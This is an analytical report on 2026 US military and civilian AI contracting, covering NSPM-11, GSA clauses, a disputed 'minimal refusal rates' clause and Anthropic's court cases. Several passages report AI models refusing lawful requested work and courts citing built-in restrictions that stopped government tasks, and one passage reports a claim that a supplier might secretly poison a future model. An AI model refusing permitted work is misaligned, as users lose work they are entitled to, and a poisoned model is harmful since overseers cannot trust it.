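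Agencies must ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company has "the capability to prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that military and intelligence staff depend on. They must also ensure that no company can materially change such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. Because the rule covers "capability", a company's promise never to switch off a model would not be enough if the company were still able to do so.

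The order is hard to apply to a company that hosts its own model, since the company can always shut down its servers. OpenAI's safety stack and its stated right to end the contract could both count as a capability to prevent use. The government might accept filters it had approved in advance, but OpenAI would then need permission to make important changes to them. Google's reported terms fit the order better because they give Google no veto and require it to help adjust its filters.

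Open models fit the "any lawful operational use" terms best. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) had argued in March that a government holding a model's weights does not depend on the supplier's policies, finances or staff clearances. This is true of the copy it already has, but the government would still depend on someone to build the next model, and an old copy would lose much of its value within a year or two.

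Claude Gov may already have met the new rule, since the District Court found that Anthropic could not alter or shut down a deployed model. Anthropic's two limits were promises it wanted from the Pentagon, which would not have let the company disable anything. Based on the text alone, an agency could probably accept both limits without violating this part of NSPM-11.

The order's operative text tells agency heads to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the order's policies. A company that negotiated a limit once and then kept to its contract would not obviously fit that description. Some readers interpreted the order more broadly than this text. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) described it as ending contracts with AI companies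 "that wish to limit how the government uses their products". Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, similarly saw it as an attempt to prevent another dispute like the one with Anthropic. That was very likely the purpose, and Trump's introduction refers to protecting "the constitutional chain of command".

The agencies can end these contracts for default, meaning the supplier has broken its obligations, or for convenience, which requires no fault. The order also covers subcontractors, so a supplier could not avoid it by selling through a firm like Palantir. Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year for relationships that national security requires, so an agency could condemn a supplier's conduct and keep using its model. They must report each exception to the White House within 30 days.

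NSPM-11 also bars agencies from using AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities". This only repeats that agencies must follow the law and their own authorisations, though it sounds close to Anthropic's surveillance limit. The Pentagon could still search ten million people's locations, as in the first case above, if its lawyers approved. The privacy group EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) said the order "pays lip service" to civil liberties. The order makes commanders and agency heads responsible for respecting those liberties, which could have some effect inside the government. But like most presidential memoranda, it creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court.

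The order did not amend any company's contract by itself, because Trump addressed it to agencies. The Pentagon would have to negotiate changes with its suppliers, use rights it already had, or wait for the contracts to expire. The Pentagon had until early October to update its purchasing procedures so that it could quickly adopt new models from several companies.

### The rewrite of Directive 3000.09

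Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and told it to review the directive every year after that. The White House did not say whether the rules should become looser or stricter. The update had to account for rapid advances in AI, respect the chain of command and fit the order's general policies, which include faster adoption of AI and reliable, controllable systems. Crowell & Moring thought the result could "radically" change the American approach to AI in war.

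There is no public sign that the Pentagon had issued the new directive by early December, three months after the deadline. It was still pending in late July, when Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the existing definitions needed updating but not replacing. The 2023 text is still the only public version, so nobody outside the government can say what a new one would contain. The Pentagon could have finished a revision without publishing it. Its duty to notify Congress does not require a public announcement, and NSPM-11 also called for a classified annex.

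Meanwhile the Pentagon has been preparing to use many more unmanned weapons. On 30 September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported that officials want the command to begin operating by October 2027. According to the memo, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress does not pass the necessary legislation. Many unmanned weapons are remotely controlled and therefore not autonomous in the directive's sense. But a remote pilot for every drone would be expensive, and an enemy could easily jam the control signals, so a command that wants large numbers of cheap drones will have good reason to let them choose their own targets.

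### What happens to a clause when the policy changes

OpenAI's weapons clause depends on what Pentagon policy requires, so the Pentagon can change the clause's effect without amending the contract or getting OpenAI's agreement. If the new directive drops "appropriate levels of human judgment" and requires only that commanders follow the laws of war, OpenAI will lose its main basis for arguing that Pentagon policy requires some human control over the drone in the second case.

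The contract cites the 2023 version of the directive only in its sentence about testing. It could therefore guarantee OpenAI 2023 testing standards for a weapon that 2026 policy allows to operate with less human judgment.

The Pentagon could also make OpenAI's clause much stricter, with immediate effect, by requiring a person to approve every lethal strike. That requirement would not add the same protection to Nvidia's agreement, because its reported terms mention only the law and the Constitution.

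Google's reported wording does not mention Pentagon policy, but officials would probably cite the new directive as evidence of what "appropriate human oversight" means. The agreement that The Washington Post reviewed commits the Pentagon to an existing policy on human oversight of weapons. Whether that commitment still holds after the policy is revised depends on whether the contract names a particular version.

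A revision would not change Anthropic's weapons limit, because the limit itself describes the forbidden use. This is its main advantage over OpenAI's clause, but it also makes the limit harder to adapt. If autonomous weapons became more reliable than human operators, the Pentagon would have to persuade Anthropic to amend the contract before it could use Claude in such weapons.

Surveillance clauses have the same weakness when they refer to executive orders and department procedures, which can be revoked quickly. NSPM-11 revoked President Biden's October 2024 memorandum on AI in national security, along with its "associated guidance". That guidance presumably included a framework that prohibited agencies from using AI to track people solely because they exercised their constitutional rights. The Constitution still protects those people, but a contract that relied on the framework would have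 immediately lost the rule it referred to.

### The civilian version

The government also sought similar rights for civilian agencies. The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts through which much of the federal government buys software. In March, a week after the break with Anthropic, GSA published a draft contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). It would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use a supplier's AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract. Google's Pentagon contract reportedly has the same phrase, so officials may have reused the wording, but the phrase is too common to prove it.

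Under the draft, an AI system also "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the supplier's discretionary policies. Suppliers would not have had to retrain a model or change its weights, so a model could have kept the refusals it learned in training. But a supplier would have had to switch off any separate filter that enforced its usage policy. If the clause conflicted with that policy, the clause would have prevailed.

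This was in some ways clearer than anything public about the Pentagon's contracts. But it was not absolute, because an agency and a supplier could have agreed to revise the licence for a particular order.

In response to strong objections from companies, GSA published a new draft on 17 June, 12 days after NSPM-11. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, found that the draft removed both the lawful-purpose licence and the ban on policy-based refusals. The new licence covered only the work described in the contract or order and, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), only the commercially available features needed for that work. For example, an agency that bought a model to draft letters about pensions could not use it under this licence to analyse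 protesters' phone records, even if the analysis was legal.

GSA issued the final clause in late September. It took the form of a class deviation, which lets an agency depart from its regulations before formally changing them (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The clause took effect on 19 October, and contracting officers can add it to existing contracts. GSA still plans a formal rulemaking with public comment, but has given no dates.

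The final clause takes precedence over conflicting company policies and terms of service, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. This would have mattered much more alongside the March lawful-purpose licence, because a supplier's ban on a lawful use would then have conflicted with the clause. Wiley lists many changes from the June draft but doesn't mention a return to that licence, so the narrower one probably survived. The government can still suspend its use of a model at any time.

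GSA's retreat weakens the argument that the government cannot work with AI suppliers unless it has a right to every lawful use, since civilian agencies evidently can. The Pentagon could answer that a commander under attack, unlike a pensions office, cannot wait for a contract amendment. That is a good reason for broad rights in combat, but a much weaker one for broad rights to analyse data about Americans.

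### Are the law and the chain of command enough?

The Trump administration bases its case for leaving limits to the government on accountability. In NSPM-11, the White House attributes public trust in the military to a chain of command that runs from elected leaders to the people who carry out a mission. An officer who orders an illegal strike can face a court martial, and a president who allows one can lose an election. A supplier that blocks a lawful strike is not accountable to soldiers or voters if people die as a result.

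A single public law would be easier to follow than separate contract terms, and fairer to the companies. The Pentagon now has at least eight suppliers. If each one negotiated its own definition of surveillance or of an autonomous weapon, an analyst might be allowed to do something with Grok but breach a contract by doing the same thing with ChatGPT. A law would also cover models that the government built itself, which no supplier's contract can do.

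Critics reply, as Amodei did, that the law has not caught up with AI. The Supreme Court's older decisions on business records date from a time when someone had to read a person's bank statements on paper, which was rarely worth the effort for an ordinary person. AI removes this practical protection by making the analysis easy, while the legal rules remain the same. The gap for weapons is that the laws of war set duties for commanders but no standard for how often a machine may mistake a civilian for a soldier. Tan also describes a lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means.

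Defenders of the government's position can accept all this and still say that the remedy is a better law. They have a point, because a contract protects people only from uses of one company's model, and the company can give that protection away in its next negotiation. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported that Congress has begun to act, at least on weapons. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, by two experts at the Council on Foreign Relations, considers what Congress should do next. But legislation can take years, and the Pentagon already has the models, so a contractual limit could at least offer some protection until a law passes.

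The appeal to the chain of command is more convincing for weapons than for surveillance. A strike on a school leaves evidence that journalists and investigators can find, so somebody may have to answer for it. People usually never learn that an agency has bought and analysed their phone records. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court threw out a challenge to Section 702 because the plaintiffs could not show that the government had collected, or was about to collect, their communications. Someone who suspected the Pentagon of using AI to analyse their movements would probably face the same obstacle.

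## July to September 2026: questions from Congress and the released contracts

Members of Congress began asking about the terms in March, before the Pentagon had announced most of the agreements. On 25 March, Senator Mark Warner and five other Democrats sent letters with nine questions to OpenAI, xAI, Amazon Web Services and others (U.S. Senate, 2026). The senators accepted that Congress is ultimately responsible for binding rules on military AI, but thought companies could reasonably set their own limits until it acted.

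The senators wrote in each letter that the company had "reportedly agreed in principle" to an "any lawful use" standard. They gave no source and used the same sentence for all three companies, so the letter to AWS is poor evidence that AWS had accepted the standard by March.

The senators asked whether engineers with security clearances had a way to warn company leaders without clearances about misuse. OpenAI's public account of its safeguards does not explain this. The senators also asked whether any contract term stopped a company from telling Congress about unlawful or unethical uses.

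The question about surveillance was easier to evade because it concerned enforceable protections only against bulk surveillance of Americans "in violation of the law". A company could truthfully answer yes by pointing to a clause that repeats the Fourth Amendment, without saying anything about purchased phone locations, which Pentagon lawyers consider legal to analyse.

### Warren's letter

The companies had until 3 April to reply. In her letter to Hegseth on 6 July, Warren complained that despite earlier requests from Congress, the Pentagon had given no details of the contracts beyond the phrase "lawful operational use". She asked for the full text of all eight agreements and any changes either side had proposed during the talks. She wanted answers by 20 July, unclassified as far as possible.

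She first asked whether the terms were identical for all eight companies. They almost certainly were not, unless the Pentagon had renegotiated some of them, because OpenAI's published surveillance clause is quite different from the one reported for Google. Her request for the reasons behind any differences was the more useful part of the question.

Warren also asked whether the Pentagon had offered any of the eight companies terms or narrower language that it did not offer Anthropic in February. OpenAI's March clause on purchased data suggests that it had, but Anthropic's last draft is unpublished, so outsiders cannot compare the two.

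Another question was whether OpenAI's terms on 1 May were the same as those of 28 February. The answer would help show whether the additions OpenAI announced in March are binding. If the Pentagon answered that nothing had changed, the additions could not be part of the contract.

The letter then asked whether the agreements allow "incidental, non-targeted surveillance". Warren used "incidental collection" more broadly than usual. The term normally means picking up Americans' messages while targeting foreigners, but she applied it to the Pentagon's purchases of large commercial datasets that include Americans. OpenAI's contract probably allows some of both kinds of collection, because the March text quoted by Axios rules out only intentional surveillance and deliberate tracking.

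The contracts did not become public that summer. In September, Biddle was still waiting for the government to release every company's classified-network agreement except OpenAI's.

Other lawmakers focused more on results than on contract terms. Law360's *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations* describes a letter in which Democrats worried that the Pentagon had put AI adoption ahead of governance, and that this may have led to faulty AI-assisted operations.

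### The defence authorization bill

Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act each year to set defence policy. Advocates saw the bill for fiscal 2027 as their best chance to regulate military AI, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, wanted more openness about companies' dealings with the Pentagon. Americans for Responsible Innovation, another advocacy group, wanted a "five-second rule" to give people at least a moment to think before approving an AI system's actions. If this meant five seconds for each decision, it would be a weak limit, because an officer could still approve 80 strikes in under seven minutes.

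The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft on 10 June. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft would write into law the requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment", which is now only Pentagon policy. It would also make the existing senior review of autonomous weapons a legal requirement. The committee had tried to make the vague word "appropriate" more concrete:

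- Operators must be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and end its attack.
- The weapon needs a fail-safe that allows manual control.
- The military must keep records of the data and logic behind target selection.
- A new repository would collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

The draft would also bar AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, though not from nuclear targeting.

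These provisions regulate the military's weapons, but they could change what its contracts permit without changing their wording. A new legal duty would narrow every "any lawful use" clause at once, including those in unpublished contracts. The Senate draft would outlaw a weapon that left no room for human judgment, so even Nvidia's reported promise to add no limits beyond the law would not cover it. OpenAI could also argue more strongly that its weapons clause applies. That clause applies only where existing rules require "human control", and a legal requirement for manual control is much closer to those words than anything in the current directive.

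The draft still might not stop a drone from choosing its own targets, because a weapon that allows supervision can presumably operate when nobody is supervising it. The committee also wanted the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies. It assigned the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that the weapons work, although the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

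The draft is weaker on surveillance. It largely follows a bill by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, which the Arms Control Association considered less specific about domestic surveillance than rival Democratic proposals. The draft would therefore change the law on weapons more than the law on purchased data, where the contracts depend most on what "lawful" means.

None of this was law by mid-October. On 15 October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared a bill the full House had passed with one that had only got through the Senate committee. A week later, the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to include strong rules on AI, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*. The two chambers have to agree on a single text before the president can sign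 it, so the Senate's rules could still change or disappear.

### What the released papers cover

The Intercept had to sue for the contracts partly because they are "other transaction agreements", which Poulson explains are exempt from disclosure on USASpending.gov, the government's public spending database. Commercial databases have some information about these agreements, but little about their terms. For example, HigherGov records that the Pentagon extended OpenAI's prototype agreement by a year and raised its potential value by one dollar, but not what the company promised in return.

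Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which helped with the lawsuit, has put the papers on its website. They are the July 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and later amendments. Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, AWS and Oracle were not part of those deals, so even a complete release would leave out five of the eight companies in the May announcement.

In all four contracts, the companies agreed to advise the Pentagon as well as supply it. They would brief officials on their models and comment on the department's AI strategy, and in return they could receive briefings on "DoD operational missions and threats". The Pentagon had therefore planned to tell its suppliers something about how it would use AI, though the contracts do not show how much it told them.

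Under the contracts, the companies also forecast the risks of their own future models. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told Biddle that this was a conflict of interest and that independent experts should assess the risks. She has a point, since a supplier has little reason to emphasise a danger that might lose it a contract. But the company also knows things about an unreleased model that outsiders don't, so the Pentagon should still ask.

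All four contracts mention refining models for "intelligence analysis, cybersecurity, and autonomous systems". Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI in war, thought this cast doubt on the limits that Anthropic and OpenAI said they had set. The phrase is weak evidence for that, because an autonomous system could be an unarmed supply vehicle or a program that defends a network. Even if the phrase referred to weapons, Anthropic's limit covered only fully autonomous ones. But the phrase does show that both companies had agreed to work on military autonomy well before the dispute.

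The later amendments added new items for the companies to deliver, but the government redacted their descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. A company could presumably agree to release anything redacted only to protect its own confidential information. OpenAI did not give Biddle its full contract, and Anthropic, Google and xAI did not answer questions about theirs.

The most important unreleased documents are the agreements that put Google's and xAI's models on classified networks. Without them, outsiders cannot check the terms that The Information reported for Google or find out whether xAI's "all lawful use" deal has any conditions. No further release seems to have been reported by early December.

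### The "minimal refusal rates" clause

A model's refusal rate is the share of requests it refuses. If staff send 1,000 requests and the model refuses 30, the rate is 3%.

The disputed clause is in an amended version of OpenAI's prototype agreement, labelled P00003. It lists "OpenAI Mission Models" among the things the company must test and refine for the Pentagon. The document defines these as models "designed for national security use cases" that "have minimal refusal rates". A separate document, signed by OpenAI and the government on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI accepted a version of P00003 that day, three weeks before its classified deal.

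OpenAI denied ever agreeing to the phrase. Its spokesperson, Nate Evans, told Biddle that the document appeared to be an early draft by the Pentagon and that the department had removed the language after OpenAI rejected it.

The government changed its account several times. The Intercept had asked only for final, signed contracts, and none of the papers it received was marked as a draft. When The Intercept asked whether the P00003 document was final, the Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon said it was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew that confirmation and said the Pentagon needed more time to investigate.

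Trevor Tiedeman, an aide in Emil Michael's office, then suggested there might be "some stray voltage or wires crossing". He promised a full explanation but stopped replying. Days later the lawyer said the document "was not the final version" and that the correct one would follow, but gave no date. Finally, Pentagon spokesperson Jacob Bliss said the phrase was not in "any active Department of War contract with OpenAI".

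A mistake by the Pentagon's records staff is plausible. The clause and the signatures are in separate documents, so someone could easily have filed an early draft with a genuine signature page. On the other hand, Pentagon staff cleared the document for release as a final contract, and the government's own lawyer confirmed it before anyone had heard OpenAI's objection. (The Intercept is also suing OpenAI over copyright, which Biddle disclosed.)

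OpenAI's denial is broader than the Pentagon's. Evans said the company had never agreed to the language, but Bliss referred only to "active" contracts. If OpenAI had accepted the phrase on 6 February and a later amendment had replaced it, Bliss's statement would still be true, but Evans's would not. There is no direct evidence that this happened, and the signed version of P00003 would show whether it did.

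That document would not show what the current contract requires. The amendment of 27 February has the same heading about testing and refining mission models, but the government redacted all the text below it. The parties may have dropped the idea or kept it in different words.

### Why refusals matter

A model's refusal can stop a misuse that nobody outside the classified network ever hears about, which a contract clause can't do. If a military model almost never refused, it would compile a file on a protester for any analyst who asked, even if the contract prohibited domestic surveillance. A promise of minimal refusals would also have undercut OpenAI's criticism of rivals for relying on usage policies.

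A low refusal rate is not necessarily bad, though, because it depends on what people ask and which requests the model declines. Suppose military staff send 1,000 ordinary requests and ten requests for files on protesters. A model that declines 50 ordinary requests and none of the ten about protesters has a refusal rate of about 5% but provides no protection. A model that declines only those ten has a rate of about 1% and is both safer and more useful.

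The Pentagon had a good reason to want fewer refusals of ordinary military requests. The consumer version of ChatGPT refused to help rank enemy combatants for drone strikes. That refusal is sensible for the public, but ranking targets for an officer to approve is lawful military work that even Anthropic's two limits allowed. But the released clause did not distinguish refusals of such work from refusals that protect Americans' privacy.

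Khlaaf thought "minimal refusal" probably meant "little or no safeguards on the model being used". This may be too strong, because OpenAI says it runs classifiers alongside its models, so a model that rarely refuses could still have a separate filter that blocks some requests. OpenAI also said in March that it was not giving the Pentagon models with their "guardrails off", according to Glover (2026), in *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* But that could describe anything from a model with all its civilian refusals to one with only a few. Separate refusal rates for lawful targeting, bulk surveillance and other kinds of request would be much more informative.

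Khlaaf was also uneasy about companies deciding which safeguards apply in war, because she considers that the state's responsibility, and here she partly agrees with the Pentagon. Her two concerns are compatible if the government sets strict public standards for refusals and the companies build models to meet them, but neither the released papers nor the January memo contains such standards.

By September the military was using these models in operations. Michael told reporters that troops using Maven, Palantir's system for analysing battlefield data, preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok much faster than both (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He did not mention how often the models refused requests.

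### The "System Oversight" section

OpenAI's 27 February amendment has a section called "System Oversight", which the government redacted in full, so it is unclear who oversees the system. The section might let OpenAI monitor how the military uses its models, which would support the company's claim that it can independently verify compliance. It might equally leave all monitoring to the Pentagon and bar OpenAI from taking part.

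Biddle found no section with that title in the papers released for Google and xAI. OpenAI's section is in the amendment that put its models on classified networks. The government has released only earlier papers for Google and xAI, not the equivalent agreements, so the missing section does not show that those companies have less oversight than OpenAI.

The terms reported in April suggest that Google may have weaker oversight than OpenAI, but the released papers neither support nor contradict that. A proper comparison would require Google's April amendment and the text under OpenAI's heading.

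## August to December 2026: the court rulings and the removal of Claude

After Anthropic refused the "any lawful use" clause, Hegseth excluded it from Pentagon work through designations under two laws, both dated 3 March. Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts. By the end of September, it had won one case and lost the other, and the Pentagon had moved nearly all its classified work to other companies' models.

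### Two laws and two cases

The older law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, dates from 2010, when Congress worried that a globalised technology industry had left military networks open to attack. It lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems to reduce the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert them. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 created a similar power, in 41 U.S.C. § 4713, but its definition of the risk refers to "any person" rather than an adversary. According to Lawfare, an exclusion under the 2018 law could cover all federal contracts. Lawfare knew of only one publicly reported use of either power before Anthropic's case.

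Challenges under the two laws go to different courts. Hickey (2026) explained in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* that a company excluded under the 2018 law has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The 2010 law has no such procedure, so Anthropic sued over that designation in the federal district court in San Francisco, its home city. It filed both cases on 9 March. Vincent reported that Emil Michael later accused the company of shopping for a friendly court in California. That accusation can't apply to the D.C. Circuit case, because Anthropic had to file there.

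The California case also covered two orders that were much broader than either designation. Trump had told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth had written that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, Hegseth's order would have barred a company that sold boots to the Army from using Claude to write its advertisements.

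### Judge Lin's rulings in California

On 26 March Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction blocking both orders and the designation under the 2010 law while the case continued. She did not require the Pentagon to use Claude and left it free to switch to other suppliers by lawful means. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay.

In her main ruling on 27 August, Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it a fair hearing and misused the 2010 law.

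To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that its speech was protected, that the government's response would deter an ordinary speaker, and that the speech was a substantial motive for that response. The government argued that statements about a contract negotiation are not protected speech. Lin disagreed, because Anthropic was discussing the proper limits on military AI, which is a matter of public concern. She relied largely on what officials had written as evidence of the motive. Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". Michael had complained in his four-page memo justifying the designation that Anthropic had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

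The government then had to show that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused the clause without commenting publicly. Lin found that it had not shown this. The Pentagon had accepted the two limits for two years, and Michael was still trying to close a deal on 4 March, the day after the designation. She concluded that officials had negotiated over the contract in private while punishing the company for its criticism in public.

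A reasonable objection is that Hegseth threatened the designation on 24 February, two days before Amodei's public refusal, and explicitly tied the threat to the clause. This suggests that Anthropic's contract position mattered a great deal. Lin answered that the press had been covering the dispute since January, and that nobody at the Pentagon had recorded a concern about supply chain risk until the dispute became public.

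Lin also held that Anthropic did not fit the definition in the 2010 law. Michael had written that the company's restrictive terms gave it an "operational veto", and that this alone met the definition. Lin read the law as covering covert acts such as planting malicious code, which is nearly the opposite of a supplier openly stating its terms and offering to leave if the customer dislikes them.

The government's account of the danger also changed during the case. On 17 March Michael said in a declaration that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off during an operation. In another declaration a week later, he dropped this claim and discussed only the risk from updates. Government lawyers eventually argued that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version. They conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, which left the Pentagon's lack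 of trust in the company as the only basis for its argument.

Lin found procedural faults too. Pentagon rules require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time. He finished it one business day after Hegseth announced the result. Hegseth also had to tell Congress which less intrusive measures he had considered, but he mentioned none in his six identical letters. The obvious alternative was to end the contracts under ordinary purchasing rules.

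However, Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she again left the Pentagon free to end its contracts with the company lawfully.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, thought Lin had undervalued the military's need for certainty. He argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that a supplier of critical AI creates "operational uncertainty" when it reserves control over lawful military uses. Two of the three judges in Washington took a similar view.

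### The D.C. Circuit's rulings

On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the exclusion under the 2018 law while it considered the case. The court weighed only the harm of waiting and did not yet decide whether the exclusion was legal (D.C. Circuit, 2026). The United States was at war with Iran, and according to MeriTalk, the judges thought a limited financial loss for one company mattered less than the danger of courts managing how the military obtains vital AI in wartime.

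The court heard arguments on 19 May. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson openly criticized Hegseth's decision.

Most of the outsiders who filed briefs supported Anthropic. They included former service secretaries, 149 former judges, Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The docket lists only one brief for the government, by Thayer.

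On 25 September the court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. Katsas, joined by Rao, wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for concluding that Claude presented a risk covered by the 2018 law. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority pointed to restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude, which had more than once stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested. The majority also cited a dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in a military operation that was still under way.

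Katsas accepted Hegseth's argument that the restrictions could endanger operations. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes his reference to "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly". The majority also rejected the claim of retaliation, finding that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because the company favoured more regulation of AI. The majority thought that balancing the risks of a new technology was a job for the president and the defence secretary.

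Henderson dissented over the definition of a supply chain risk. According to the Clearinghouse's summary, she argued that Anthropic "did fall" within the definition, but that would be a reason to agree with the majority, so the summary almost certainly omits a "not". If so, she and Lin reached the same conclusion under two different laws.

The majority's concern about refusals is reasonable in general, because a company that believes its model should not do something has a motive to train the model to refuse, and the Pentagon cannot easily inspect the result. But the evidence about Anthropic's military product was weaker than the majority's language suggests. The best-documented refusals, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, came from the commercial version of Claude. Lin found that Anthropic had no technical way to enforce the two limits on the version it made for the Pentagon,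 and that the military tested each new model before using it.

The same reasoning could apply to companies that accepted the Pentagon's terms. OpenAI says it runs its own safety stack and has full discretion over it. If a supplier's built-in restrictions are a supply chain risk, OpenAI's control of its filters is arguably a greater risk than two contract clauses that Anthropic could not enforce.

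### How the two outcomes fit together

| | The 2010 law | The 2018 law |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Source of the risk, as the law defines it | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Early ruling | 26 March: blocked the designation | 8 April: left the exclusion in force |
| Main ruling | 27 August: unlawful | 25 September: lawful, by two votes to one |

Both orders can be in force at the same time. Lin struck down the designation under the 2010 law, along with the bans on civilian agencies and on unrelated business with contractors. The D.C. Circuit left the 2018 exclusion in place. A civilian agency can therefore buy Claude, and the boot supplier can use it for advertising, but military contractors cannot use it on defence contracts.

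The difference between the laws explains part of this. A company that bargains openly is hard to call an adversary, but the 2018 definition does not require an adversary. Anthropic's complaint that the D.C. Circuit requires no "evidence of hostility or bad motive" suggests that the majority interpreted the law that broadly.

The courts' factual findings are harder to reconcile. Lin concluded that Anthropic's public criticism was a main reason for the government's actions, while the September majority concluded that the contract dispute was. They also disagreed about whether Anthropic had a fair chance to respond. Anthropic (2026) told the D.C. Circuit that it received one of Hegseth's written determinations only on 19 March, ten days after it had sued. Lin concluded that a chance to object afterwards was not enough without a real emergency. She relied on a D.C. Circuit decision from nine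 days earlier, which required the Pentagon to hear from a company before listing it as a Chinese military company. The majority, however, found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair opportunity to contest the exclusion.

#### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the same three judges or the full D.C. Circuit. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic also warned that American companies could be punished for refusing Pentagon demands. *Tech Industry Concerned by DC Court Ruling in Pentagon Anthropic Dispute* (Jones, 2026) reports concern from a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic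 in court.

The full court rarely rehears cases, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought it probably would rehear this one. He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch. The request was still pending when he wrote on 20 November.

### What the rulings say about a supplier's limits

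The Pentagon may refuse a supplier's terms and buy from someone else. Lin called this undisputed, and Anthropic had offered to help with the handover. Neither ruling gives a company a right to sell to the military on its own terms.

Whether the Pentagon may go further and punish the supplier is still contested. Neither court held that the government may retaliate against a company for criticising it. The D.C. Circuit's majority denied that the exclusion was retaliation and treated it as protection against a risk. An exclusion not only ends a contract but also stops other companies from using the supplier's product in their own work for the Pentagon. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, pointed out that the department had chosen this rarely used power instead of the ordinary ways of winding down a contract. Under the September ruling, a supplier that insists on limits may lose customers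 who were willing to accept them.

No court has held that the law requires an "any lawful use" clause. The clause comes from Hegseth's January memo, which is department policy, and Hegseth or a successor could withdraw it. The D.C. Circuit allowed the Pentagon to treat Anthropic's refusal as a security risk but did not require it to, and the department can still accept limits from a supplier it trusts. It appears to have done so in OpenAI's March clause on purchased data.

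### Moving classified work off Claude

In early March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all the department's systems within 180 days, by the start of September. Lin's injunction did not prevent this, because she never required the Pentagon to keep using Claude and the exclusion under the 2018 law stayed in force.

The move ran slightly late. On 10 September Michael said that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. Palantir's Maven system had switched months earlier. By early October the Pentagon had told the BBC that it no longer used Anthropic's products.

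Michael repeated his argument against depending on a single model, but that doesn't explain why Claude could not be one of several.

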